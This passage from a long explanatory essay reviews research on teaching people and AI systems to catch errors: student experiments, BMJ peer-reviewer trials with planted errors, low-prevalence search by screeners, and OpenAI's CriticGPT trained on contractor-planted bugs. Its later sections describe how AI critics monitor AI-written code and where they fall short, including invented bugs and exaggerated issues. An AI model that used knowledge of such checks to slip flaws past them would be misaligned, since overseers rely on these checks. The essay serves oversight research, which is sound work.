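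Whether the course as a whole produced any transfer is unclear, because students did not attempt the unpractised tasks beforehand. The nine-month scores come from only 82 students, who had attended three more critical-thinking lessons in the meantime, so the later gains cannot be attributed to the original exercise. The measure of transfer was also crude, with four questions that correlated weakly with one another. Still, van Peppen and colleagues report that earlier experiments on unbiased reasoning consistently failed to produce transfer to new types of problem. They find this worrying because nobody can train students on every bias they will meet. The same problem applies to raters, who cannot be trained on every error.

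The syllogism questions come closest to a rater's work, since the student judges whether someone else's argument holds. Among students who took all the tests, scores on individual questions suggest that this skill improved least. Averaged over the four groups, conjunction scores rose from about 24% to 63% immediately after practice, while syllogism scores rose from about 30% to 36% and had reached only about 46% nine months later. It may be easier to learn one rule about probabilities from a short exercise than to learn to judge an argument separately from its conclusion. The questions also changed between the first two tests and may not have been equally hard, which could explain part of the difference.

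### Predicting other people's mistakes

Another way to test what people have learned from errors is to ask them which mistakes they expect. *The effect of worked examples on student learning and error anticipation* (Barbieri, Booth and colleagues, 2021) did this with 75 eighth-graders in four algebra classes. Each of two teachers taught one class with the ordinary workbook and one with a version in which worked examples replaced about half of the practice problems. Some examples were correct, some contained a marked error, and some were incomplete. The classes used the workbooks for about two months.

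Before and after, the pupils named two mistakes that a seventh-grader might make when solving 5x − 2 = 8. One good answer is subtracting 2 from both sides instead of adding it. The researchers separated specific answers like this from general ones, such as "putting random numbers", and counted how many types of specific error each pupil named.

In the classes with examples, this number rose from an average of 0.70 to 1.46, and in the other classes it rose from 1.03 to 1.32. The difference between the gains was significant (p = 0.032). For the total number of specific errors, the difference between the gains was not quite significant (p = 0.053). Much of the larger gain reflects a lower starting point, and the two sets of classes ended only 0.14 types apart. The measure was also a single question, and with only four classes it is hard to separate the effect of the workbook from other differences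 between them.

Predicting mistakes is a different skill from noticing them, but it may influence what people look for when they check work. If they mainly look for the mistakes they expect, they could overlook common ones. In both sets of classes, pupils often predicted errors with variables and with like terms, such as subtracting 2 from 5x, although earlier research cited by Barbieri and colleagues had found that neither type was among the most common in first-year algebra. They rarely predicted errors involving the equals sign.

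Barbieri and colleagues also describe the test of negative knowledge that Heemsoth and Heinze used in their fractions experiment, where studying incorrect examples increased that knowledge. Pupils saw a worked solution and chose which step was wrong, so the test did not measure false alarms. The result is evidence that studying errors helps pupils locate errors, at least in the topic they have just studied.

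### Making errors on purpose

Wong's three experiments found far transfer from working with errors, but the students wrote the errors themselves. In each experiment, 40 undergraduates in Singapore studied two short science texts, one on cyclones and one on vaccines. With one text, they rewrote every sentence to include a plausible error, crossed the error out and corrected it. For example, a student might write that bats are birds that fly, then replace "birds" with "mammals". In the first two experiments, they replaced a phrase in each sentence of the other text with a correct alternative, such as "warm-blooded animals with fur" for "mammals". They had 25 minutes for each text.

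Making deliberate errors improved students' memory in the first experiment. They recalled 11.6 of 45 ideas from the text they had falsified and corrected, compared with 9.1 from the other text. The second experiment tested whether students could apply the ideas in a distant field. In one question, they had to explain how controlled burning prevents wildfires by the same principle as inoculation. Students averaged 2.85 out of 4 after making errors and 2.23 after writing correct alternatives (d = 0.49).

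The third experiment compared making errors with finding them. For one of the texts, students received the correct version and a version in which another student had planted an error in every sentence. They corrected each error and then wrote a correct alternative phrase. They scored 2.03 on the transfer questions, against 2.80 for the text in which they had made the errors themselves (d = 0.61). Finding other people's errors also added no measurable benefit over writing correct alternatives alone, which had led to a score of 2.23 in the previous experiment.

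This is only weak evidence against error-finding exercises. Students had the correct text in front of them, so they could find each error by comparing words, without judging whether a statement was true. They also had more to do in the same 25 minutes. Most importantly, on the transfer questions students only had to apply a scientific idea that was already named for them. Nobody tested whether they had become better at catching errors, so the far transfer Wong found was not transfer of that skill between subjects.

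The experiments suggest that raters might benefit from writing flawed solutions as well as looking for flaws. Wong cites a similar finding by Kapur (2014). Before the same lesson, some students produced their own wrong solutions to a complex problem and others evaluated their classmates' wrong solutions. Those who produced their own understood and transferred the material better. Neither study measured error detection.

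### Grading AI solutions in an algorithms course

Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas (2026), in *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?*, compared error-finding with ordinary problem solving in a crossover study of 220 students taking a third-year algorithms course at Purdue University. Each of the six homework assignments had three exercises that were the same for everyone and a harder fourth. In the first half of the course, Group A graded an AI solution to the fourth exercise while Group B solved it. The groups swapped tasks after the midterm exam. The researchers randomly assigned whole study groups so that classmates who worked together would have the same task.

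One problem involved building the longest possible amusement park ride from parts that climb and drop, without going below ground. Students who were grading gave the problem to ChatGPT-4o, which is now well out of date, and judged its answer. If they found a bug, they had to point to it and argue whether it was minor, like a slip in calculation, or major, like a missing step in the proof, but they didn't have to correct it. The model failed to sort the parts first, and it often tracked only one quantity where the solution needs two.

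| Average score | Students who graded | Students who solved |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth exercise, first half (out of 10) | 5.97 | 5.85 |
| Fourth exercise, second half (out of 10) | 6.72 | 4.15 |
| Midterm exam (out of 101) | 60.7 | 61.8 |
| Matched midterm question (out of 15) | 1.62 | 1.95 |
| Matched final exam question (out of 15) | 5.43 | 5.79 |
| Second-half topics on the final exam | 46.4% | 45.9% |

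Students earned more homework points when they graded an AI solution than when they solved the problem themselves, and almost all of the difference came from the harder second half. This does not show that they learned more, because the two tasks were marked differently and one may have been easier to score well on. Solvers needed a correct algorithm, a proof and a running-time analysis, while graders earned points by identifying what was wrong with the AI solution.

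None of the differences on the exams was statistically significant. Each exam included a question that relied on the same key idea as one of the graded homework problems. The midterm question was so hard that the median score was zero in both groups, so it was unlikely to reveal a difference. The final exam question was more informative, and the groups did about equally well on it. Total scores on the final exam provide little evidence about grading versus solving, because every student had done both by then.

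The midterm showed no significant difference between the groups. The 95% confidence interval ran from 4.8 points in favour of solving to 2.6 points in favour of grading, so replacing a few problems with grading probably had no large effect on exam performance. The interval may be too narrow, though, because it treats students as independent when the researchers had assigned them by study group. Dickey and colleagues argue that allowing for study groups would reinforce the null result. It would make a significant difference even less likely, but it would also widen the interval, which would then rule out fewer possible effects. The treatment was also small, since before the midterm it changed only three exercises worth 10 of the 100 points on each assignment.

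Dickey and colleagues caution that the lack of a significant difference does not prove the two activities equivalent, and that their exams may not have captured the ability to recognize subtle flaws in plausible solutions. The matched questions asked students to devise algorithms. The results would fit either possibility, that students who graded became much better at catching flawed algorithms but no better at designing them, or that they gained nothing. To distinguish the two, the exam would have needed to ask students to judge unfamiliar solutions, some flawed and some sound.

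The homework scores can't fill this gap. The researchers chose problems that ChatGPT-4o consistently got wrong in their trials, and the flawed solutions fell into two or three recurring patterns. Students therefore got plenty of practice diagnosing errors but little practice recognizing correct solutions. For future versions, Dickey and colleagues suggest asking students to name the first invalid step, construct a case where the algorithm fails, and propose a fix.

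### Judging whether a proof is valid

Proof validation, or deciding whether a supposed mathematical proof proves its claim, is one of the closest classroom equivalents to checking AI reasoning. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis review evidence in *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* that undergraduates do it poorly. Students tend to focus on the algebra and neglect the surrounding words, which often contain the logic. In one study, they rarely spent more than two minutes on an argument, and some accepted arguments despite finding a logical flaw in them. Eye-tracking research found that students moved their gaze between lines less often than mathematicians did.

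Hodds and colleagues suspected that students could reason well enough but were not reading carefully. They tested a 15-to-20-minute course in self-explanation. The course used slides or a booklet to teach students to identify the main idea in each line of a proof and explain the line using earlier lines or their own knowledge. Students saw a demonstration and then practised on another proof without feedback.

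In the first experiment, 38 students took the training and 38 read about the history of mathematics. All 76 then studied a proof that there are infinitely many primes of a certain form, explained it line by line, and answered questions about it. Trained students averaged 18.2 out of 28, compared with 14.2 for the others (d = 0.95). The trained group also gave about twice as many real explanations, as opposed to paraphrases or remarks like "OK, this makes sense".

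A second experiment, with usable data from 28 students, tracked eye movements. Trained students looked at each point for longer and moved between lines more often, even after the researchers adjusted for total reading time. They again scored higher on comprehension. The third experiment took place in ordinary lectures with 107 first-year students. The benefit was smaller (d = 0.41), but it transferred to a different proof 20 days later, without further training, and had barely shrunk (d = 0.35).

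All three experiments tested comprehension, with questions such as which justification best explains a step or how two lines are logically related. None asked students to decide whether a proof was valid. Hodds and colleagues consider their results consistent with the idea that students miss logical errors because they read carelessly, but they did not test whether students who read more carefully catch more errors. Hodds (2014) also points out in *Improving proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics* that all the participants came from one British university.

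Comprehension and validation can come apart, as in this supposed proof that if n² is even, then n is even:

1. Suppose n is even, so that n = 2k for some whole number k.
2. Then n² = 4k², which is 2 × 2k².
3. So n² is even.

Each line follows from the one before, and a student could explain them all correctly. But the argument starts by assuming that the number is even, which is what it is supposed to prove, so it establishes only the converse, that an even number has an even square. The flaw is easier to miss because the original claim is also true. Hodds and colleagues list failure to reject an argument for the converse among undergraduates' mistakes.

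Self-explanation training might help with this kind of error, because trained students commented more often on how a line served the goal of the proof. It could also backfire, because students who practised finding reasons why each line was right might invent a plausible reason for a line that is wrong.

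## Training expert reviewers and inspectors with planted errors

Most of the students in these experiments had to solve problems or understand a proof. Peer reviewers, who read research papers before journals publish them, have to judge whether someone else's reasoning holds. Researchers have tested them on papers with planted errors. Airport security screeners look for threats in bags, almost all of which are harmless. Many countries require airports to plant false threats among the real bags, both to train screeners and to see who misses them.

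### A randomized trial at the BMJ

The largest trial of training for reviewers took place at the BMJ, a general medical journal. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, report that 609 reviewers (607 in a later analysis of the same trial) agreed to take part, about half of those considered. The researchers randomly assigned the reviewers to three groups. The first was due to attend a full-day workshop on what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomized controlled trial (a study that assigns treatments by chance). The second received a self-taught package by post, based on the same materials, and the third got no training.

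All the reviewers received the same three papers. Each was a published report of a randomized trial comparing ways to organize clinical work, a subject that reviewers from any branch of medicine could follow. The researchers disguised the papers and inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each. Reviewers got the first paper before the training, the second two to three months after it, and the third about six months later. The researchers used the planted errors to test the reviewers, but the training itself was a general course in appraisal. The study therefore provides direct evidence of how well such a course prepares people to catch planted errors, but only indirect evidence of how well practising on planted errors would.

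Reviewers in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) missed most of the nine major errors in each paper, finding on average 2.58 in the first, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. The three groups did about equally well on the first paper but differed on the second.

| | No training | Workshop | Self-taught package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in second paper (of 9) | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
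| Major errors found in third paper (of 9) | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |
| Recommended rejecting second paper | 76% | 84% | 92% |

On the second paper, the self-taught group found 1.00 more major errors than the untrained group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.37), and the workshop group found 0.83 more (0.47 to 1.19). On the third, these differences shrank to 0.66 and 0.47 and were no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for scores on the first paper and for multiple comparisons. They describe the benefit as no longer apparent.

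The gap narrowed because the untrained reviewers improved faster than the trained ones, who also found slightly more errors in the third paper than in the second. The untrained reviewers may have learned from reviewing two badly flawed papers. The weaker ones may also have dropped out, since reviewers who left after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67).

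Cochrane's 2023 systematic review, *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, covers ten randomized trials with 722 reviewers and 491 manuscripts. Its result on error detection comes from a single trial of 418 reviewers, in which trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7, a difference of 0.55 (confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90). These numbers match the third BMJ paper if the two trained groups are combined, and *Keep calm and carry on* gives 418 as the smallest number of reviewers for any of the three papers. Combining the groups makes the estimate more precise, which may be why the interval excludes zero when the separate, adjusted comparisons were not significant.

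Cochrane rates the certainty of this result as low. If the estimate is right, a short course still helps reviewers find about half an error more on average several months later, but they still miss almost two thirds of the major errors.

Other measures of reviewing improved even less. On a five-point scale of review quality, the self-taught group scored 0.29 higher than the untrained group on the second paper, less than the 0.4 difference that the researchers had decided beforehand would matter to editors. About four in five reviewers who took either kind of training expected their reviews to improve. Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, pooled trials of training, including the BMJ's, and found no improvement in review quality. Adding a statistical reviewer improved the final papers by 0.58 standard deviations, although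 this result comes from two small trials with a different measure of success. A journal that wants to catch statistical errors may do better to add a statistical reviewer than to train its usual reviewers.

### Which errors reviewers found

Reviewers most often noticed biased randomization, a fault in how a trial assigns people to treatments, which can make the groups differ from the start. For each paper, more than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context. One possible reason is that anyone appraising a trial knows to check the randomization, while a problem with context may not be visible in any one sentence of the methods.

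The researchers suspect that scores were low partly because some reviewers stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject a paper. A reviewer who stopped after finding two errors may have made the right decision but would still score two out of nine. Hit rates for individual errors are therefore a poor guide to how often reviewers would accept a paper with only one major error.

A paper's conclusion can also affect how many errors reviewers find. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarizes an experiment by Emerson and colleagues in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each read one of two versions of a trial report. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference between treatments. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and rated the methods higher in the positive version, although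 they were identical. Knowledge of research methods did not prevent this bias, which is similar to the mistake van Peppen and colleagues tested for in their students with syllogism questions, where people judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems right.

### Better judgement or a harsher standard

Trained reviewers in the BMJ trial were more likely to recommend rejection, and all three papers were bad enough to deserve it. The higher rejection rate could mean that the course improved reviewers' judgment or that it made them harsher, since a reviewer who rejected everything would also have got a perfect score.

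The evidence is mixed. Trained reviewers found more of the planted errors in the second paper, which suggests that they had better reasons for rejecting it. But the self-taught group's lead in rejections was 16 percentage points on the second paper and 17 on the third (91% against 74%), while its lead in errors found fell by a third. We would expect this if part of the lasting effect was a stricter standard. The error counts are also inconclusive, because the researchers counted only planted errors. A reviewer who made more criticisms of every kind would have found more of the planted errors by luck, and nobody counted unfounded criticisms.

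To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would have needed to know how often each group rejected sound papers. Suppose untrained reviewers would reject 20% of them. On the equal-spread model of signal detection, a rise in rejections of flawed papers from 76% to 92% with no change in sensitivity would raise that figure to about 44%. The course would have improved self-taught reviewers' judgement if they rejected 25% of sound papers, but made them harsher and slightly less discerning if they rejected half.

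The researchers had suitable papers because they had started from published reports. A future trial could give every reviewer a mix of corrupted and original papers and count both wrongful rejections and unfounded criticisms. The originals would need checking first, since published papers contain natural errors too.

### A checklist for inexperienced reviewers

Reviewers can also work through a list of specific things to check. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) tested COBPeer, an online tool that provides such a list, on 119 manuscripts submitted to medical journals. The errors in these manuscripts occurred naturally, and most were omissions, such as failing to report a treatment's harms or how the researchers had concealed the assignment of patients.

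COBPeer covers nine items. Eight come from CONSORT, a guideline on what reports of randomized trials should contain, and the ninth is whether the authors changed their main outcome after registering the trial. For each CONSORT item, the tool lists the details the report should include, and the user marks each as present or missing. The users were 119 early-career researchers, mostly physicians, who had never reviewed a trial manuscript. They first completed a training module, where they practiced using the tool on two published extracts per CONSORT item and received detailed feedback. Each then checked one manuscript.

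Chauvin and colleagues compared their verdicts with the combined comments of each manuscript's journal reviewers (2.5 on average). Pairs of experienced systematic reviewers supplied the correct answers. The published counts cover 1,071 items and are detailed enough to calculate sensitivity and criterion.

| | Beginners with COBPeer | Usual peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate items flagged (hit rate) | 84% | 19% |
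| Adequate items flagged (false-alarm rate) | 37% | 20% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.31 | −0.04 |
| Criterion c | −0.32 | 0.86 |
| Items judged correctly per manuscript (of 9) | 6.39 | 5.03 |

The beginners flagged far more items than the usual reviewers, but they were also much better at telling adequate items from inadequate ones. The usual reviewers were no more likely to complain about an inadequate item than an adequate one. This reflects less badly on them than it might seem, because nobody had asked them to check these items, they had many other things to assess, and not commenting on an item did not mean they considered it complete.

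The beginners raised false alarms partly because the COBPeer tool classes an item as incomplete if a single listed detail is missing, whereas the experts objected only if the gap would seriously hinder someone summarizing the evidence. The difference was greatest for harms, where the beginners caught 97% of inadequate reports but also flagged 92% of adequate ones. For trial registration, which is much easier to verify, they caught 89% and wrongly flagged only 5%.

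It is unclear whether the beginners succeeded because of the tool or the training. They had both, and they also had a single narrow task and knew that they were in a study. Nobody tested them without the tool after the training, or with the tool before it. During training they averaged 60% and judged only 32% of the extracts on participant flow correctly, which suggests that they had not mastered the material. This makes it more likely that the tool helped them most, by making them look for each detail. A reminder to look may not be enough, since Cochrane found, with moderate certainty, that emails asking reviewers to check items on reporting checklists had little or no effect on how completely papers were reported.

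An experiment could separate the effects of the tool and the training by giving reviewers one, the other, both or neither, and asking all of them to check the same nine items. Even if the tool alone proved to be enough, it would help only with faults that someone had thought to list, such as a proof's failure to cover the case of zero.

### Why people miss rare targets

The reviewers in the BMJ trial saw only flawed papers, but many checkers must stay alert for a fault that almost never appears. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate in North American breast cancer screening at three or four cancers per 1,000 women. Psychologists have studied this problem with visual search tasks, in which people report whether a target is present, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag.

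Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, an effect now called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives their miss rates as 7% when half the images contained a target and 30% when 1% did. Mitroff and Biggs later studied a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, some of them extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports how often players spotted them.

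| Experiment | How often targets appeared | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | 50% of images | 7% |
| Wolfe and colleagues | 1% of images | 30% |
| Mitroff and Biggs | each item more than 1% of the time | 8% |
| Mitroff and Biggs | each item less than 0.15% of the time | 73% |

Wolfe and colleagues varied how often there was anything to find, while Mitroff and Biggs compared rare items with common ones in the same game. Mitroff and Biggs's result suggests that people can be alert to threats in general and still miss an unusual one. Mitroff gives the example of mammograms, where cancer may be present in up to 1% of cases but any particular sign of it may be ten times rarer.

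When targets are rare, people need more evidence before reporting one, but they do not seem to become worse at recognizing them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches where about half the images had targets with searches where targets were rarer. People's criterion for reporting a target was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rarer, but their sensitivity, or ability to recognize targets, hardly changed (0.13 standard deviations, not significant). Radiologists and security officers showed the same pattern as novices. The true shift in criterion is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

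Some shift is sensible because a suspicious item is more likely to be harmless when targets are rare. But the shift does damage when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as with a bomb or a tumour.

### Planting targets among real work

Wolfe and colleagues (2007) reduced the effect by inserting a short burst of images into the middle of a long search for rare guns and knives. Half the images in the burst contained a weapon, and people were told after each one whether they had been right. They missed fewer weapons in the rest of the search, where they got no feedback. Caruso and colleagues attribute this to a lower criterion that lasted beyond the burst. *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, by Hopkin, describes a later test in which Wolfe's group had newly trained airport screeners search five sets of bags. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth.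 The screeners were better at detecting threats in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

Airports test screeners with threat image projection, a system that inserts a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly detection rate falls below a set standard have to take remedial training. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research in which threat detection rose in airports that adopted the system compared with airports that had not. Screeners also found the work more engaging. The American performance data are classified, so outside researchers can't easily check how well the system works or which settings work best.

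Becker and colleagues tested planted targets in controlled experiments. In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar L shapes, and 10% of the ordinary images contained a T. Adding 50 planted images with feedback raised the hit rate on the ordinary images. Scattering the planted images through the session worked as well as showing them in one burst. False alarms stayed at about 1%.

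In the second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how many of the planted targets were of each kind. When every planted target was a T, students got better at finding Ts, but the improvement did not transfer to Os, and the reverse held when every planted target was an O. Students improved more at finding a letter when a larger share of the planted targets were that letter.

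Eye tracking in the third experiment showed why. Students given mostly one planted letter looked first at shapes resembling it. They inspected about 17 of the 24 shapes with or without planted targets, so they were not searching more thoroughly. They never looked at the target in 12.5% of the images that contained one, down from 17.8% without planted targets. But planted targets did not reliably change how often students looked straight at a target and failed to recognize it.

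Becker and colleagues suggest that planted targets increase sensitivity, because hits rose without a measurable rise in false alarms. However, a lower criterion, meaning a greater willingness to report a target, is harder to rule out than they suggest. In their fourth experiment, planting targets raised the hit rate from 69% to 74%. If a lower criterion alone had caused that increase, it would have raised a false-alarm rate of 1.0% to only about 1.5%. The researchers acknowledge that false alarms were too rare to calculate d′, the standard measure of sensitivity, although the eye movements do support the view that people searched in better places.

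The fourth experiment also compared planted targets with and without feedback. People improved even without feedback, apparently because they came to expect more targets. Feedback still seemed to help with the less common planted letter, perhaps because people would not otherwise have known when they had missed one.

Feedback on every item can make people less willing to report errors. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted further in studies that gave feedback after each image than in studies that gave none. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Supervisors should therefore be wary of giving raters the right answer to every item, and might give feedback mainly on planted errors.

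### From images to arguments

None of these search experiments used written reasoning, but some of their findings probably apply to it. The higher criterion appears in professionals as well as students, and in tasks as different as reading medical scans and spotting road hazards. A rater who has approved 200 sound solutions in a row may well start to dismiss doubts about the next one. Like scans, written solutions also stay in view, so a checker can go back to a doubtful step.

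Rarity can also make people stricter. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted ambiguous items into categories without feedback. As examples of one category became rarer, people put more borderline cases in it. Some items were descriptions of scientific experiments, which people judged as ethical or unethical, a task closer to reading an argument than looking for a gun is. Raters who get no feedback and see few real errors might therefore start to object to harmless steps. Whether they become too lenient or too strict probably depends on their feedback and on how clear-cut the errors are.

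The benefit of planted targets may carry over less well to checking worked solutions. Screeners know roughly what a gun looks like, and planted guns help them look in the right places. A reader who goes through a solution line by line already looks at every step, and misses a subtle error by reading the incorrect step and accepting it. This resembles a screener looking at a target without recognizing it, and planted targets did not reliably reduce that kind of miss. Planted errors might still help readers who skim, or who check the algebra and skip the words around it.

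The lack of transfer from T to O is another reason for caution. If the same is true of reasoning, planting arithmetic slips among the solutions a rater checks would make the rater look harder for arithmetic slips but might not help them find missing premises. Becker and colleagues used simple shapes with almost nothing in common, and they think varied examples from one category, such as weapons, might help people find other members of it. Nobody has shown that this works for categories of reasoning error.

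Planted errors can also measure how much a rater misses during normal work, as projected threats do for screeners, but only if they are hard to tell from natural errors. Some BMJ reviewers discovered that the test papers came from published articles. A few therefore assumed the papers were good, while others realized that someone had tampered with them and looked harder for errors.

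## Training AI critics on errors inserted by people or by rule

Each reviewer in the BMJ trial read three corrupted papers, whereas an AI checker can train on tens of thousands of corrupted programs or arguments. To produce them, developers have paid programmers to insert errors one at a time and have written rules that insert errors automatically.

Pradel and Sen (2018), in *DeepBugs*, used simple rules to insert errors into 100,000 JavaScript files, for example by swapping the two inputs to a function. They assumed that most of the original code was correct and trained classifiers to tell it from the changed code, which the classifiers did with 89% to 95% accuracy. They also inspected 150 of the classifiers' warnings about unaltered code and found that 102 pointed to real bugs or other faults. Training on inserted errors therefore helped find natural ones, but only of the three narrow kinds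 that had been inserted, and the inspection could not show how many natural bugs the classifiers missed. *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (2021) replaced the fixed rules with a model that learned to insert bugs that were hard to detect.

These systems detected bugs but, unlike a critic, did not explain them in words. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's critiques. CriticGPT, which OpenAI announced in 2024, appears to be the first large project to train a critic mainly on errors that people planted.

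### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

CriticGPT is a version of GPT-4, a model now several generations old. In one published example, a user asked ChatGPT for a function that opens a file only if the file is inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's function checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir", so it would also open files in a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT quoted the faulty line, explained the security hole and suggested a safer check. It also exaggerated the importance of other issues in the code.

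That was a natural error, but most of the training used planted ones. OpenAI collected them from contractors who also rated ChatGPT's answers and had a median of five years' experience with Python. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* describes the process:

1. A contractor edits code that ChatGPT has written, inserting a subtle bug.
2. The contractor writes an explanation of the bug, as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code.
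3. The contractor checks that a current critic misses the bug in at least one of three tries.
4. The contractor ranks four critiques of the code, three by models and one based on the contractor's own explanation. They also rate whether each critique mentions the planted bug, misses serious problems, raises trivial complaints or describes bugs that don't exist.
5. OpenAI trains a reward model to predict the overall rankings and uses reinforcement learning to raise the critic's scores, as in ordinary training on human ratings.

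The check in step 3 is lenient because a bug passes if the critic misses it even once in three tries. A bug that the critic catches 90% of the time has a 27% chance of passing (1 − 0.9³), and one that it catches half the time has an 88% chance. The check therefore mainly removes bugs that the critic almost always catches, and OpenAI did not strictly enforce it. The researchers still report that it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, both for critics and for themselves. They updated the critic twice during the months of data collection, so contractors had to get their bugs past ChatGPT at first and an early CriticGPT later.

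OpenAI also used a search procedure that generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest total score. The total is the reward model's score plus a bonus for each passage the critique comments on. A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also report more bugs that don't exist. Changing the bonus is therefore much like moving the criterion in signal detection.

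### Why a known bug makes ranking easier

Suppose one critique of a program says that it fails on an empty list, and another says that it mishandles time zones. To compare them, a rater who doesn't know what is wrong with the program has to check both claims and look for serious problems that neither critique mentions, which is the work the critic is supposed to help with. A rater who has just planted a bug in the handling of empty lists can see immediately that the first critique found it.

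OpenAI's data support this reasoning. Contractors agreed with one another more about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about its other qualities. They also agreed more about which of two critiques was better overall when the code contained a planted bug whose description they could read. Greater agreement gives the reward model a more consistent pattern to learn.

In one experiment, the researchers trained critics only on comparisons of critiques of unmodified answers. These critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that disagreement among raters produced a worse reward model. But unmodified answers also contain fewer serious bugs for critics to learn from, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. A follow-up could help separate them by having contractors rank critiques of the same planted bugs and telling only some contractors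 what the bugs are. The original experiment's evidence is also weaker than OpenAI's main results because GPT-4, rather than people, judged the critiques.

Knowing the bug can also bias the rater. Contractors usually gave their own critiques higher marks than independent raters did. They may also have undervalued a critique that pointed out a real bug in ChatGPT's original code if they had missed it.

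### What CriticGPT caught and what it invented

OpenAI tested CriticGPT on planted bugs held out of the training data and on natural bugs that a rater had already noticed in ChatGPT's code. Contractors from the same pool also reviewed the programs. They could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per program.

Both CriticGPT and an ordinary ChatGPT model caught far more of the planted bugs than the paid reviewers. The researchers think this was mainly because unaided reviewers made fewer comments, and also because they sometimes lacked necessary knowledge, such as familiarity with a particular Python library. Part of the models' lead may therefore come from making more comments rather than from being better at recognizing bugs.

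On planted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The preference was weaker on natural bugs:

| Comparison on natural bugs | First critique preferred | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% | 58% to 67% |
| Person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% | 56% to 65% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 57% to 69% |

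OpenAI published 69% confidence intervals. The table shows them converted to the usual 95%, which makes them about twice as wide.

None of these percentages measures the share of bugs caught. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) says that people with CriticGPT's help outperform people without it 60% of the time, but that figure is how often a second contractor preferred the assisted critique. The natural bugs were also relatively easy to find, since a person had already caught each one.

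Every program in both test sets was flawed, so the tests could not measure how often CriticGPT would object to correct code. Raters did record whether a critique described a bug that didn't exist. CriticGPT invented bugs less often than ChatGPT but much more often than human reviewers, and the researchers acknowledge that its rate was still quite high.

OpenAI then used CriticGPT to look for errors in ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. Most of these answers did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. When second raters checked "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

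The difference between 24% and 6% exaggerates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. If it had reported problems in half of the answers, the 24% would amount to 12% of all answers. Contractors also rejected about three quarters of the reported problems as wrong or too minor to matter much. Still, CriticGPT found hundreds of errors that people had missed, mostly in material unlike its training data. This looks like transfer across subjects, which the classroom experiments never tested. However, OpenAI did not report how many of these errors the model would have found without training on planted bugs, so the training may not explain why it found them.

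### People and critics working together

In another experiment, contractors began with a review that CriticGPT had filled in. They could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, but added new ones less often. These human-critic teams wrote more thorough critiques than people alone and about as thorough as CriticGPT alone. They invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT but more than people working alone.

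A stricter critic would also invent fewer bugs, but it would miss more real ones. At the same level of thoroughness, the teams made fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT did at any setting of its length bonus. This suggests that the contractors could tell some good comments from bad ones and did not simply shorten the critiques.

However, critiques did not help people judge difficult programs. OpenAI gave contractors pairs of solutions to competition problems, one that passed all the tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. Critiques from an early critic made no significant difference, apparently because the critic couldn't find the bugs either. This experiment is a more direct test of whether a critic improves human judgement than the preference ratings are, because it scored people's choices against a known answer.

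### Critics after CriticGPT

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a later OpenAI system that reviews changes to software. They say that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was unsuitable for practical use. The later system can search a whole code base and run programs, while CriticGPT saw one short answer at a time. In tests, an earlier model found more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it had these abilities. By October 2025, the system was reviewing more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI. They do not say whether the system's training used planted bugs.

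They deliberately accepted a lower hit rate in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. By their reasoning, a comment is worthwhile if the following sum is positive:

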